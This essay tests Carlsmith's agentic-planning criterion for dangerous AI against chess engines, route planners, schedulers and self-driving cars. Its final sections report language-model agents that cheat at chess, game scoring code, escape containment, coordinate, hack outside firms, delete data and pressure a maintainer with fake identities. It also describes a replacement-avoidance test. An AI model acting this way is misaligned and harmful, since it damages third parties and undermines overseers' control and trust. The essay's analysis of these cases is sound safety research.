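# Counterexamples to agentic planning as the criterion for dangerous AI

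## What the planning criterion says and what would count against it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of anything else that would permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential. One influential argument that advanced AI poses such a risk focuses on systems that make plans and carry them out. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joe Carlsmith wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divides the argument into six premises: (1) by 2070, people will be able to build capable planning systems; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the faulty systems will seek power over humans; (5) humanity will permanently lose control as a result; and (6) this loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith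 estimated the probability that all six are true at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%.

The planning criterion is the claim that agentic planning (Carlsmith's term) distinguishes dangerous AI systems from others. It has apparent counterexamples in both directions. A chess engine threatens nobody even though it plans, and a computer worm can disable thousands of machines without planning. Whether these cases count against the criterion depends on what "planning" and "dangerous" mean, and the meaning of "dangerous" is the bigger difficulty.

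### What counts as planning

Carlsmith says a system engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. His central example is a person in New York who plans a trip to San Francisco and then takes it. He divides this kind of thinking into two parts.

- (a) The traveller has a world model, a representation of how actions lead to outcomes. This flight lands by noon, the bus takes days, and leaving the house at eight means missing the plane.
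- (b) She selects actions whose outcomes score well by her own criteria, such as price, hours and sleep.

Then she buys the ticket and sets the alarm. She can learn that eight o'clock is too late without missing a plane, because the model lets her compare outcomes before they happen. Pulling a hand off a hot stove looks different because it is a fixed response to a stimulus, with no comparison of futures. But Carlsmith warns that the line between the two blurs. All complex thought consists of simple steps, so finding reflexes inside a system does not settle whether the whole system plans.

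The model also has to drive what the system does. A language model that continues the words "here is an excellent business plan" may produce a good plan without choosing its output to further any objective, and Carlsmith does not count that as agentic planning. He made this a separate condition in a 2025 essay, noting that an AI can be capable of planning while a particular piece of its behaviour does not result from a plan.

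People dispute whether humans actually do (a) and (b), and Carlsmith doesn't try to settle the question. He needs only that humans do something close enough to (a) and (b) to justify predicting their behaviour, at least sometimes, as if they did. He applies the same standard to machines, so a system counts as a planner if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well. Rohin Shah, summarising the report in the Alignment Newsletter (2021), called this "a very broad definition" and pointed out that it doesn't require a literal planning algorithm.

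Carlsmith also does not require a planner to have an explicit objective function (an internal formula that scores outcomes) or to maximise expected utility (always choose the option with the highest probability-weighted value). Its objectives can be short-term, complicated, or different between situations. A system still counts as a planner if it plans only when given a task and has no aims in between, or if it only answers questions.

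A planner can also be made up of several modules. Suppose a company automates its chief executive's long-range planning. One program forecasts how a plan would affect earnings, and another generates plans that the first rates highly. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the plan into jobs for further programs. None of these programs pursues the company's earnings on its own, but the combination does, and Carlsmith counts it as a planner.

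Carlsmith rules out thermostats, bottle caps, forest fires, balls rolling downhill and robots twitching at random. A forest fire produces much the same result from many starting points, so it would count as an agent under any definition that looks only for robustly achieved outcomes. It fails Carlsmith's criterion because it has nothing close to a model of the world. He prefers "planning" to "trying" for a related reason, which is that people will say a microwave is trying to warm the food, but not that it is planning to. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo do count, as do some self-driving cars as he understands them. He left open the case of AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, because whether it represents the consequences of its strategies cannot be inferred from how long and flexible they are.

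### Two difficulties with "close enough"

Reviewers disagreed with Carlsmith about which systems the standard covers. Ben Garfinkel, whose review appears with Carlsmith's replies in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, thinks of planning as using simulation to improve behaviour. His test is whether a system can get better at a task without new experience, as a person can find a shorter route for their errands by thinking for a minute. A neural network with frozen weights and no internal loops fails that test, however large it is. Carlsmith replied that such a network could still simulate the results of several actions and choose between them, which he would count as planning even if the network never improved. The two could therefore agree on how a network behaves but disagree about whether it plans.

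The criterion also risks being circular. Carlsmith most wants to support predictions of roughly this form: if power would further a system's problematic objectives in some situation, and its model puts it in a position to recognise that, we should expect it to seek power there. He says he tried to build the validity of such predictions into his definitions, but he admits that looser notions of planning may not support them and that it is easy to slide between the loose notion and the strict one. A defender of the criterion could exploit this by saying that any planner that seeks no power was never close enough to the strict notion to count, which would make counterexamples impossible. For the test to be fair, whether a system plans has to be judged on evidence other than its record of harm.

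### From planning to power

Planning is only one of the three properties that define an APS system (advanced, planning, strategically aware) in Carlsmith's argument. A strategically aware system plans with a world model broad enough to represent what gaining or keeping power would achieve. As a rough gauge, it could answer questions such as what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people turning it off, about as well as a human could. An advanced system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion. AlphaGo plans, but it is not an APS system because its model covers only the Go board.

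The case for using planning as the criterion rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that planners with very different goals tend to find the same means useful, including power. Power here means anything that helps with many different goals, such as money, computing power or freedom from shutdown. In an example adapted from Carlsmith, an AI controls an electrical grid, and a fault in its objectives leads it to rank plans only by how much electricity reaches town A. If its model of the world covers only cables and switches, its plans will involve only those. If the model also covers engineers, computers and the off switch, some of the available plans will involve breaking into extra computers to calculate better, or preventing the engineers from replacing the system. An AI that selects the highest-scoring plan will choose one of these if it gets the most electricity to town A. It doesn't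 need to have been given a desire for power, and the same reasoning would apply if its goal were to save electricity.

Each step of that reasoning has critics. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, he says, but he would not rob a bank to get it because he has other values. He thinks the leading arguments do not establish the third claim, which the case for catastrophe needs. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the reasoning. He models an agent whose final goals an observer does not know, and shows that power, on several definitions, is useful for most goals the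 agent might have. But often nobody can rank the agent's options by power without knowing its goals, so the result is of limited use for predicting what the agent will do. It is more useful when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

Carlsmith has since conceded that he left instrumental convergence "too amorphous". On his newer account, a system with some incentive to seek power will do so only if it expects that to beat its best alternative, after weighing its chance of failing, how bad failure would be, and what it would have to do along the way. It also has to care about outcomes far enough ahead for the power to be of use. This account allows for many planners that do no harm. He still thinks existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions on agency and motivation, but he is less sure about the incentives.

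Garfinkel questioned whether planning is special. If keeping the queen is useful in chess, a program that plays enough games will learn to protect its queen without ever looking ahead. Ordinary learning could produce power-seeking in the same way. Carlsmith grants that a version of the argument can rest on a system's tendency to bring about certain outcomes across many circumstances instead of on planning, but he finds the argument strongest when it relies on planning. I think Garfinkel's own account of why planning might matter is more practical. A would-be world conqueror who had to learn by trial and error, as people learn to ride a bicycle, would alarm everyone long before succeeding, whereas one who rehearsed in an opaque internal simulation might not.

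### Two meanings of "dangerous"

Carlsmith distinguishes the power-seeking systems he fears from ordinary failures of technology, such as plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns, which can do terrible damage but only passively. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but it does not try to spread or change its behaviour when the clean-up crew arrives, whereas a power-seeking agent would work against the crew. He also argues that a system that does not seek power can cause harm only with the power it already has, and will not fight to keep that power when people intervene. He therefore finds it much harder to see how people would fail to notice and contain such a problem before it became existential.

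"Dangerous" can mean able to do great harm, or able to do harm that resists correction. On the first meaning the planning criterion is false, since a nuclear reactor can do great harm and plans nothing, which Carlsmith doesn't deny. The reactor is no counterexample on the second meaning. The hard cases there are things like pathogens and computer viruses. Both copy themselves, and pathogens also evolve around the measures people take against them. Carlsmith says in a footnote that they are a closer analogy to AI than nuclear contamination is, but that they lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence. He is right, but this leaves open whether agency is the only thing that can make harm resist correction. It therefore helps to define harm that resists correction as harm whose source persists, spreads or adapts when people try to stop it, whether or not anything intends this.

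Passive damage is not always the lesser worry. The claim that people would contain it assumes that they have time and that the system did not start with enough power to do irreversible harm in one go. An automated system that controlled nuclear weapons could do such harm without seeking more power than its owners had given it.

### Sorting the cases

The criterion can err by marking a harmless system as dangerous (a false positive) or by missing a dangerous system or process (a false negative). How strongly either error counts against the criterion depends on whether planning is meant to be necessary for danger, sufficient for it, or merely typical of it.

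Whether something is a counterexample also depends on how many of Carlsmith's conditions the criterion includes. A chess engine is a false positive if the criterion is planning alone, but not if it also requires strategic awareness. Carlsmith agrees that Garfinkel's couch potato, who weighs up going to the gym and stays in, is a strategically aware planner, so ruling out this example takes a third condition, advanced capability. Adding conditions removes false positives, but it can also add false negatives and never removes them, because something dangerous must then meet every condition to be covered.

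For any proposed counterexample there are three things to ask:

1. Does it plan? The evidence should come from how it works or how it handles new situations.
2. What harm can it do, both with the access it has and with the access it could get?
3. Does that harm resist correction?

In Carlsmith's original version of the grid example, the system sends power only to town A during certain storms. This could badly harm town B, but engineers can fix the problem because the system doesn't try to keep them away from the controls. A version that planned ways to lock them out could begin with the same blackout and the same faulty objective, and only the answer to the third question would differ.

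## Chess engines, route planners and industrial schedulers

Chess engines are the usual example of harmless planners and the easiest to inspect. It is debatable whether many systems meet Carlsmith's loose standard for planning, but chess engines clearly do, because their code contains an explicit procedure for working out possible futures and choosing between them.

### How a chess engine picks a move

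Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, works in four steps.

1. It lists the legal moves in the current position and works out the position that each one leads to.
2. It does the same for the opponent's replies, then for its own answers to those, and so builds a tree of possible continuations.
3. It stops at some depth and gives each final position a score, measured roughly in pawns.
4. It passes the scores back up the tree, taking the highest score wherever it is to move and the lowest wherever the opponent is. Programmers call this minimax.

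Suppose White can either capture a knight with the queen or make a quiet developing move. After the capture, Black might push a harmless pawn, which leaves White three points up, or take the queen, which leaves White six points down (three for the knight, minus nine for the queen). After the quiet move, Black's two replies leave White 0.2 or 0.5 points ahead. Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so the capture is worth −6 and the quiet move 0.2. The engine calculates this before moving, so it plays the quiet move and avoids losing the queen.

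Alpha-beta pruning makes it practical to search deep trees. Once the engine has calculated that the quiet move guarantees 0.2, it needs to find only one Black reply that makes the capture worse than that, and it can skip the rest. Scores are also unreliable in the middle of an exchange, so the engine plays out any pending captures before scoring the position. For years Stockfish's score was a weighted sum of features that people had chosen. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety among them. A neural network now does the scoring. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the developers trained it on the evaluations of millions of positions, and the same alpha-beta search uses its output.

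AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues built at DeepMind, plans differently. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome between −1 (loss) and 1 (win). The probabilities limit the breadth of the search and the estimate limits its depth, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. The program simulates hundreds of lines from the current position, favouring moves that look good or that it has seldom tried. It scores the position at the end of each line and averages these scores back up the tree. Averaging suits a neural network because the network's errors tend to cancel out, whereas minimax carries the largest error to the top. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games and lost none, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It was given only the rules and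 learned the rest by playing against itself.

The rules of chess gave AlphaZero a perfect simulator of the game. Its successor MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), replaces the simulator with three learned functions. The first turns what the program observes, such as a board or an Atari screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a hypothetical move, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third predicts good moves and the final outcome from a hidden state. MuZero searches through these predicted states as AlphaZero searches through real positions.

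At each step the search picks the move with the highest value of roughly

Q + 1.25 × P × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this move),

where Q is the move's average result so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P is the network's first guess at how good it is. Say the search has tried one move 80 times, with Q = 0.60 and P = 0.5, and another 20 times, with Q = 0.55 and P = 0.3. The formula gives 0.68 for the first and 0.73 for the second, so the search looks at the second move next even though its results have been worse. When time runs out, the program favours the move it has visited most. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, Go and shogi without anyone telling it the rules, and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

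### A route planned by hand

Route planners use the same components in a simpler form, since there is no opponent. Suppose an ambulance has to get from its depot to a hospital, and the roads take these times in minutes: depot to bridge 2, depot to mill 4, depot to quarry 5, bridge to mill 1, bridge to station 8, mill to station 5, mill to hospital 10, station to hospital 3.

Dijkstra's algorithm, which Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, repeatedly takes the place nearest to the start that it has not yet processed, treats the travel time to that place as final, and checks whether going through it gives a faster route to anywhere else.

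| Place settled | Minutes from depot | What the planner learns |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | 0 | bridge 2, mill 4, quarry 5 |
| Bridge | 2 | mill drops to 3, station 10 |
| Mill | 3 | station drops to 8, hospital 13 |
| Quarry | 5 | nothing new |
| Station | 8 | hospital drops to 11 |
| Hospital | 11 | finished |

The fastest route, by the bridge, the mill and the station, takes 11 minutes. A refinement called A* adds an optimistic estimate of the remaining time to the time already travelled. If the quarry lies in the wrong direction, at least 12 minutes from the hospital, any route through it takes at least 17 minutes, so A* never searches onward from it.

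A route planner plans in Carlsmith's sense, with a list of roads as its world model and total time as its objective. A human dispatcher with the same objective might also phone the police for an escort or lobby the council for a new bridge. The algorithm can't include either in a plan, because it can only choose from the roads on its list.

### Why the search never turns up a plan to gain power

A chess engine, route planner or industrial scheduler has a set of states it can represent, a set of actions, a rule for what each action does to a state, and a way of scoring the results. Its search can return only sequences of those actions, and it can rank one sequence above another only because of differences in those states. It would select a power-seeking plan only if some action led to a state with more money, more computers or a disabled off switch, and the score were higher as a result.

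AlphaZero's designers published its states and actions, so readers can check what they include. Silver and colleagues encode a chess position as 119 eight-by-eight grids. Most of them show where each type of piece stands now and stood in the previous seven positions, and the rest cover repetitions, castling rights, whose turn it is and two move counts. There are 4,672 possible actions, each of which moves a piece from one square to another. The grids represent nothing outside the game, such as the opponent's mood, the electricity supply or the person at the keyboard.

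Instrumental convergence describes chess engines fairly well within the game. A queen helps with almost any plan, so engines try to gain and keep queens. Stockfish's old scoring formula also explicitly rewarded mobility, which is roughly the number of options a player has. A chess engine seeks the kind of power that its model can represent, which is useless outside chess.

Steve Omohundro, one of the first people to argue that AI systems would seek power by default, used a chess player as his example of a dangerous system. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a rational robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. If a roboticist unplugged it, it would win no more games, so it will try to prevent that, by killing the roboticist if necessary. More computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, would help it win, so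 it also has reason to break into computers and rob banks. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, shortens the argument about unplugging to the observation that a robot can't play good chess while it is switched off.

"The Basic AI Drives" argues that a chess-playing robot would resist being unplugged, because an unplugged robot can't win games. The reasoning is sound for that robot, whose goal covers every game it might ever play and whose model of the world includes the roboticist and the plug. Stockfish is a very different machine. It scores positions on a board, and being switched off is not a board position, so Stockfish has no score for it.

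*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, makes much the same reply to Omohundro. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers gave it, so it is impossible by definition for any amount of computing power to lead the program to strategies outside that space. The post concedes that a wider search space changes the case. If people teach chess to a military drone that can already identify and kill combatants, it says, they shouldn't be surprised when the drone kills its opponent.

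"By definition" is right for AlphaZero but a little too strong for MuZero. Nobody defined MuZero's hidden states, and Schrittwieser and colleagues say that these need not match the true state of the environment. In principle they could represent anything that helped to predict moves, outcomes and rewards. They stay limited to the game because the training data contain only boards or screens, moves and scores, and never show an operator switching the program off. MuZero's list of real actions is still fixed, but a designer who trained the same algorithm on richer data could not count on its model staying narrow.

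Carlsmith classes AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero as planners, and he thinks self-driving cars, like AlphaGo, lack strategic awareness. As he understood it in 2021, a self-driving car combines long-range route planning over a crude map with short-term predictions of what others on the road will do. Neither seemed to him broad enough to count as strategic awareness, though he adds that he hadn't investigated this. If he is right, a criterion that requires strategic awareness excludes the cars as well as the game programs.

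### Planners in daily use

Games are an easy case because a game-playing program can act only on the board. The record of industrial planners is a better test of whether planning makes an AI dangerous, because they control physical things and some have done so for decades.

Carlsmith's hypothetical AI that runs an electrical grid has a real counterpart. Grid operators decide every day which power stations to switch on and when, a problem engineers call unit commitment. Suppose a coal plant costs $2,000 to start and $20 per megawatt-hour to run, and a gas plant costs $200 to start and $50 per megawatt-hour to run. To supply 40 megawatts for one hour, gas is cheaper ($2,200 against $2,800). For four hours, coal is cheaper ($5,200 against $8,200), so the right choice at six o'clock depends on demand at nine. Real versions involve hundreds of generators and limits on power lines and on how fast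 plants can change their output. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, D.C., has solved them since the mid-2000s by mixed-integer programming, a method for optimising over yes-or-no choices. The programs choose among generator schedules, and their options have never included locking out an engineer.

The delivery company UPS plans its drivers' routes with a system called ORION, which it began rolling out widely in 2013 and was using on about 55,000 US routes by 2016. The number of possible orders for 120 stops has 199 digits, so the software looks for a good order without trying to prove that it is the best. UPS estimated that ORION saved about 100 million miles of driving a year.

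In May 1999 NASA gave a planner more independence than either of these when a program called Remote Agent took charge of Deep Space 1, a probe about 60 million miles from Earth. Controllers sent the program goals instead of commands. It worked out its own timetable for the engine and the camera, and revised the timetable when controllers simulated equipment failures. On the second day, a timing bug in the part that carried out the plans left the ion engine running when it should have stopped. Controllers shut the program down, then ran a shorter test three days later that met the remaining goals. Remote Agent's model covered the probe's electrical power, its engine and the ways its parts could break, which is much closer to self-preservation than anything in chess. The model didn't include the possibility that people on Earth would end the experiment, and the program did nothing to stop them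 when they did.

Self-driving cars are the hardest of the four cases because they plan among people. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo says its cars had covered 271 million miles without a driver and had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over that distance (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). An independent study covering about 50 million miles also found a lower crash rate, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*).

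Waymo's driverless cars have also made mistakes that look alarming for a planner. On November 5, 2026, three of them drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were driving slowly to hold back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. Waymo told the Associated Press that the construction-zone encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in the rest of the country. Five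 of its 13 operating areas had offered them, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

The planner probably treated the patrol cars as slow vehicles and looked for a way to pass them, although trying to get around the police can look like resisting control. For a few seconds, the officer in front of the car faces the same behaviour in either case, but what happens next would differ. A strategically aware car that aimed to keep moving would have reason to avoid patrols in future or to interfere with the company's ability to stop it. The cars did neither, and they stayed off the freeways after the company withdrew them.

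Potter reports that Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over construction zones, and in June had filed a recall report describing more than a dozen incursions. The department found that earlier fixes hadn't worked. The fault did persist, in a sense, but because the repairs were inadequate, and a permit change was enough to keep the cars off the freeways.

### Side streets and Braess's paradox

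Most of the harm these planners do comes from what their objectives leave out. A navigation app that minimises a driver's travel time uses the length and speed of a residential street in its calculation, but not the noise or the children playing there. In January 2018, Leonia, a small New Jersey town next to the George Washington Bridge, closed about 60 streets to non-residents at rush hour because so many commuters were following navigation apps through the town.

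Good advice to each driver can also make every driver slower. The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that adding a road to a network can lengthen everyone's journey. In a standard version of his example, 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city by one of two routes:

- The northern route starts with a narrow bridge, which takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it, and continues on a wide highway that always takes 45 minutes.
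- The southern route starts with an equally wide highway (45 minutes) and ends with an equally narrow bridge (T/100 minutes).

The drivers split evenly, 2,000 to each route, and everyone takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then a short street opens from the end of the northern bridge to the start of the southern one, with a travel time close to zero. The first driver to use it crosses both bridges in about 40 minutes and saves 25. Others follow until all 4,000 are crossing both bridges and the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, 15 more than before the street opened. No driver can do better by switching alone, since going back to either highway would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

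A dispatcher who could assign all the routes would send just 500 drivers over the connection, and the average would fall slightly, to 64.7 minutes. Those 500 would take 45 minutes and everybody else 67.5. This is roughly what happens when only a few locals know a shortcut. If an app offers the shortcut to everyone, the average rises to 80 minutes, even though each recommendation is correct for the driver who receives it. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that when delays increase linearly with traffic, the total travel time of drivers who each choose their own fastest route is at most a third longer than under the best possible assignment.

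The damage is passive, although less so than a chemical spill, because the app adapts somewhat. If a town closes one side street, the app sends drivers down the next one. But it only chooses among the roads that remain. It cannot contest a closure or hide the traffic from the council, and it does not plan further ahead in case the council acts again. Closing the connecting street in Braess's example brings the trip back to 65 minutes. Leonia needed 60 closures instead of one, which is expensive and annoying, but the closures did not become harder to make.

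### Are they safe only because they are weak?

A sceptic could reply that today's schedulers aren't clever enough to seize power, so their harmlessness is no evidence about strong planners.

Chess is a good test of whether strength alone leads to power-seeking, because chess engines are very strong. Deep Blue beat the human world champion in 1997, and engines have kept improving since. Stockfish's developers removed its hand-built scoring in August 2023, and Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases* puts that version about 250 Elo points below the neural network. Elo measures playing strength, and a gap of that size means the stronger side wins about 81% of the available points. If strength alone led to power-seeking, some sign of it should have appeared as the engines improved, but they still only choose moves.

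Extra computing power also improves a planner's choices without broadening its model. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero up to 10 seconds a move at Go, after training it with searches of about a tenth of a second, and its play improved as much as that of a program with a perfect simulator. In Atari games, more search stopped helping after about 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there. Neither result suggests that a longer search extends planning beyond the game. Chess engines show the same separation between the quality of a planner's choices and the breadth of its model, since decades of work have greatly improved their moves but they still model only chess.

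The objection fails for chess because nothing outside the board helps an engine find a better move. It has more force for planners that work in the open world, where a broader model often makes for a better planner. A self-driving car, for example, drives better if it can distinguish a patrol car that is holding back traffic from one that is merely slow. California wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably recognise and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lets them back onto the freeways. To provide that proof, Waymo will probably have to give the cars a richer model of what the people around them are doing.

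That is still a long way from strategic awareness, and a car that understands traffic breaks should be safer than one that doesn't. But it means that driving systems probably won't stay as narrow as chess engines did as they became more capable. Even in chess, only dedicated engines are this narrow. General-purpose language models have sometimes cheated when playing on a computer they could also control.

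## Language-model agents whose plans reach the real world

Language-model agents plan, as chess engines do, but their world models extend beyond a board to computers, companies and people, and often to the fact that someone is testing the agent. Comparing the two shows what changes when a planner can represent other people's property and its own supervision.

### How a language model becomes an agent

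A language model on its own only continues text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to a program that runs a loop:

1. The program gives the model a task, a list of tools (such as a command line or a web browser) and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model writes out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, followed by a tool call, which is a command in a fixed format.
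3. The program runs the command and adds the result to the record.
4. The model continues from the longer record, and the loop repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget.

To fix a bug, for example, the model might request the error log, open the file named in the log, change a line and rerun the tests. Nobody has to approve the steps in between. One of the runs described below lasted almost 1,900 actions.

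The loop lets a model write down several options, compare their likely results and revise its plan after seeing what happened. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns that this written reasoning is an incomplete guide to what drives a model. An agent's behavior when its circumstances change is better evidence that it plans.

### Cheating at chess

In 2025 four researchers at Palisade Research (Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish) asked language models to beat the chess engine Stockfish. The models were losing, but they could run commands on the computer running the game. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1, edited the game state or its files in a substantial fraction of trials without anyone suggesting it. Two models without reasoning training, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet,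 tried similar workarounds only after the researchers hinted that normal play would fail.

Both sides in these games were planning, but Stockfish could choose only among legal moves. A language model with a command line can also change the recorded position, which leads to something that looks like a win.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet evidently had broad enough world models to cheat, since they tried it after a hint, but breadth alone did not lead them to the idea. The reasoning models may have cheated because they looked further ahead or because they were trained differently. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and so can also reward shortcuts.

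Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tried to separate these explanations. They regard the chess study as a single toy setting, and built eight others to measure specification gaming, or scoring well in ways nobody intended. In one, a model has to summarise several articles, one of which is an empty file. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring code, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary. Every leading model they tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings.

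They also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170% (56% for DeepSeek's R1). Letting a model reason more had a much weaker effect. All the models gamed more at high effort than at low, but the two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning at all. Some of this behaviour may therefore be a habit learned in training, much as Garfinkel's chess program learns to protect its queen without looking ahead.

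### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government disclosed that agents had attacked real organisations or people during cybersecurity tests. The agents were supposed to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Testers had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

OpenAI's incident was the largest. On July 7, OpenAI started experiments with tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to break into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to private records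 and code.

Two staff members of the evaluator METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) trace it to a mistaken belief. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for using the wrong method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting its flag.

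The agents weighed risks to their own tasks. One had set up an experiment that would have sent the others information about the scorer. It estimated that the experiment had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its own task, so it removed the experiment minutes before submitting. Comparing outcomes and acting on the comparison is planning by Carlsmith's standard, although the agent was wrong about the scorer.

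Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open.

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security firms that scan new packages. The model used credentials from one of them to enter a real company's database.
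- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Across four runs it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts, but stopped when it recognised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, had deliberately given its agents internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also notes. In the most serious case, the model proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused,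 and the institute has found no resulting harm.

The safeguards failed in different ways. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that OpenAI's agents escaped containment, Anthropic's had an accidental connection and UK AISI's had a deliberate one. He thinks the common failure was a lack of monitoring.

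### Did the agents seek power?

Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack during the busiest hour for joining. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
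| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not check these classifications in detail, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, did much of their analysis. Still, the 66 agents interested in infrastructure and credentials fit instrumental convergence well, because these resources help with almost any task, and many agents joined without a clear idea of how the attack would help with their own.

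Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 also tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, so that it could open an account on the Python repository. When that failed, it found a free way to register. This resembles Carlsmith's newer account, in which a planner seeks power only when that seems better than its alternatives. Mythos 5 sought money only to complete one step of the task, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the task in any of its four incidents.

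Some of OpenAI's agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to wreck their own runs, though a drive to keep power should have made them protect those runs. One hesitated because it had a very large budget left, then agreed after others urged it to sacrifice itself. It reasoned that its chance of success was already close to zero.

However, this is only a weak test of self-preservation, because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, and staying switched on afterwards could not help with its task. A group of agents can also keep what it has gained without any member trying to survive. The agent that founded the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer later directed hundreds of other agents.

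Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues came closer to testing self-preservation directly. In one of their settings, a model sorts a user's email and finds a colleague's recommendation to replace the model with a better assistant. They measured how much more often the model told the user to ignore this message than a similar one about replacing a Slack assistant. They interpret any difference as a sign that the model wants a high rating, but a wish to avoid replacement could produce the same difference. The setting was not among the three with the highest average rates of gaming.

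The investigation of the OpenAI agents also left out relevant events. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only July 7 to 13. By the end of that period, agents had gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system, and they continued to compromise the company's infrastructure afterwards. Wijk and colleagues do not know whether or how the agents used that access, so their findings about the agents' motives can't establish what happened next.

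### Did the harm resist correction?

OpenAI had already tried to fix the problem once. In late June, agents had used an internal software repository to leave one another messages and had gained administrator access to it. Their activity caused an outage on July 4, and two days later OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the repository, which erased the messages. The next experiments began on July 7, and within a day the agents in them were exchanging messages again.

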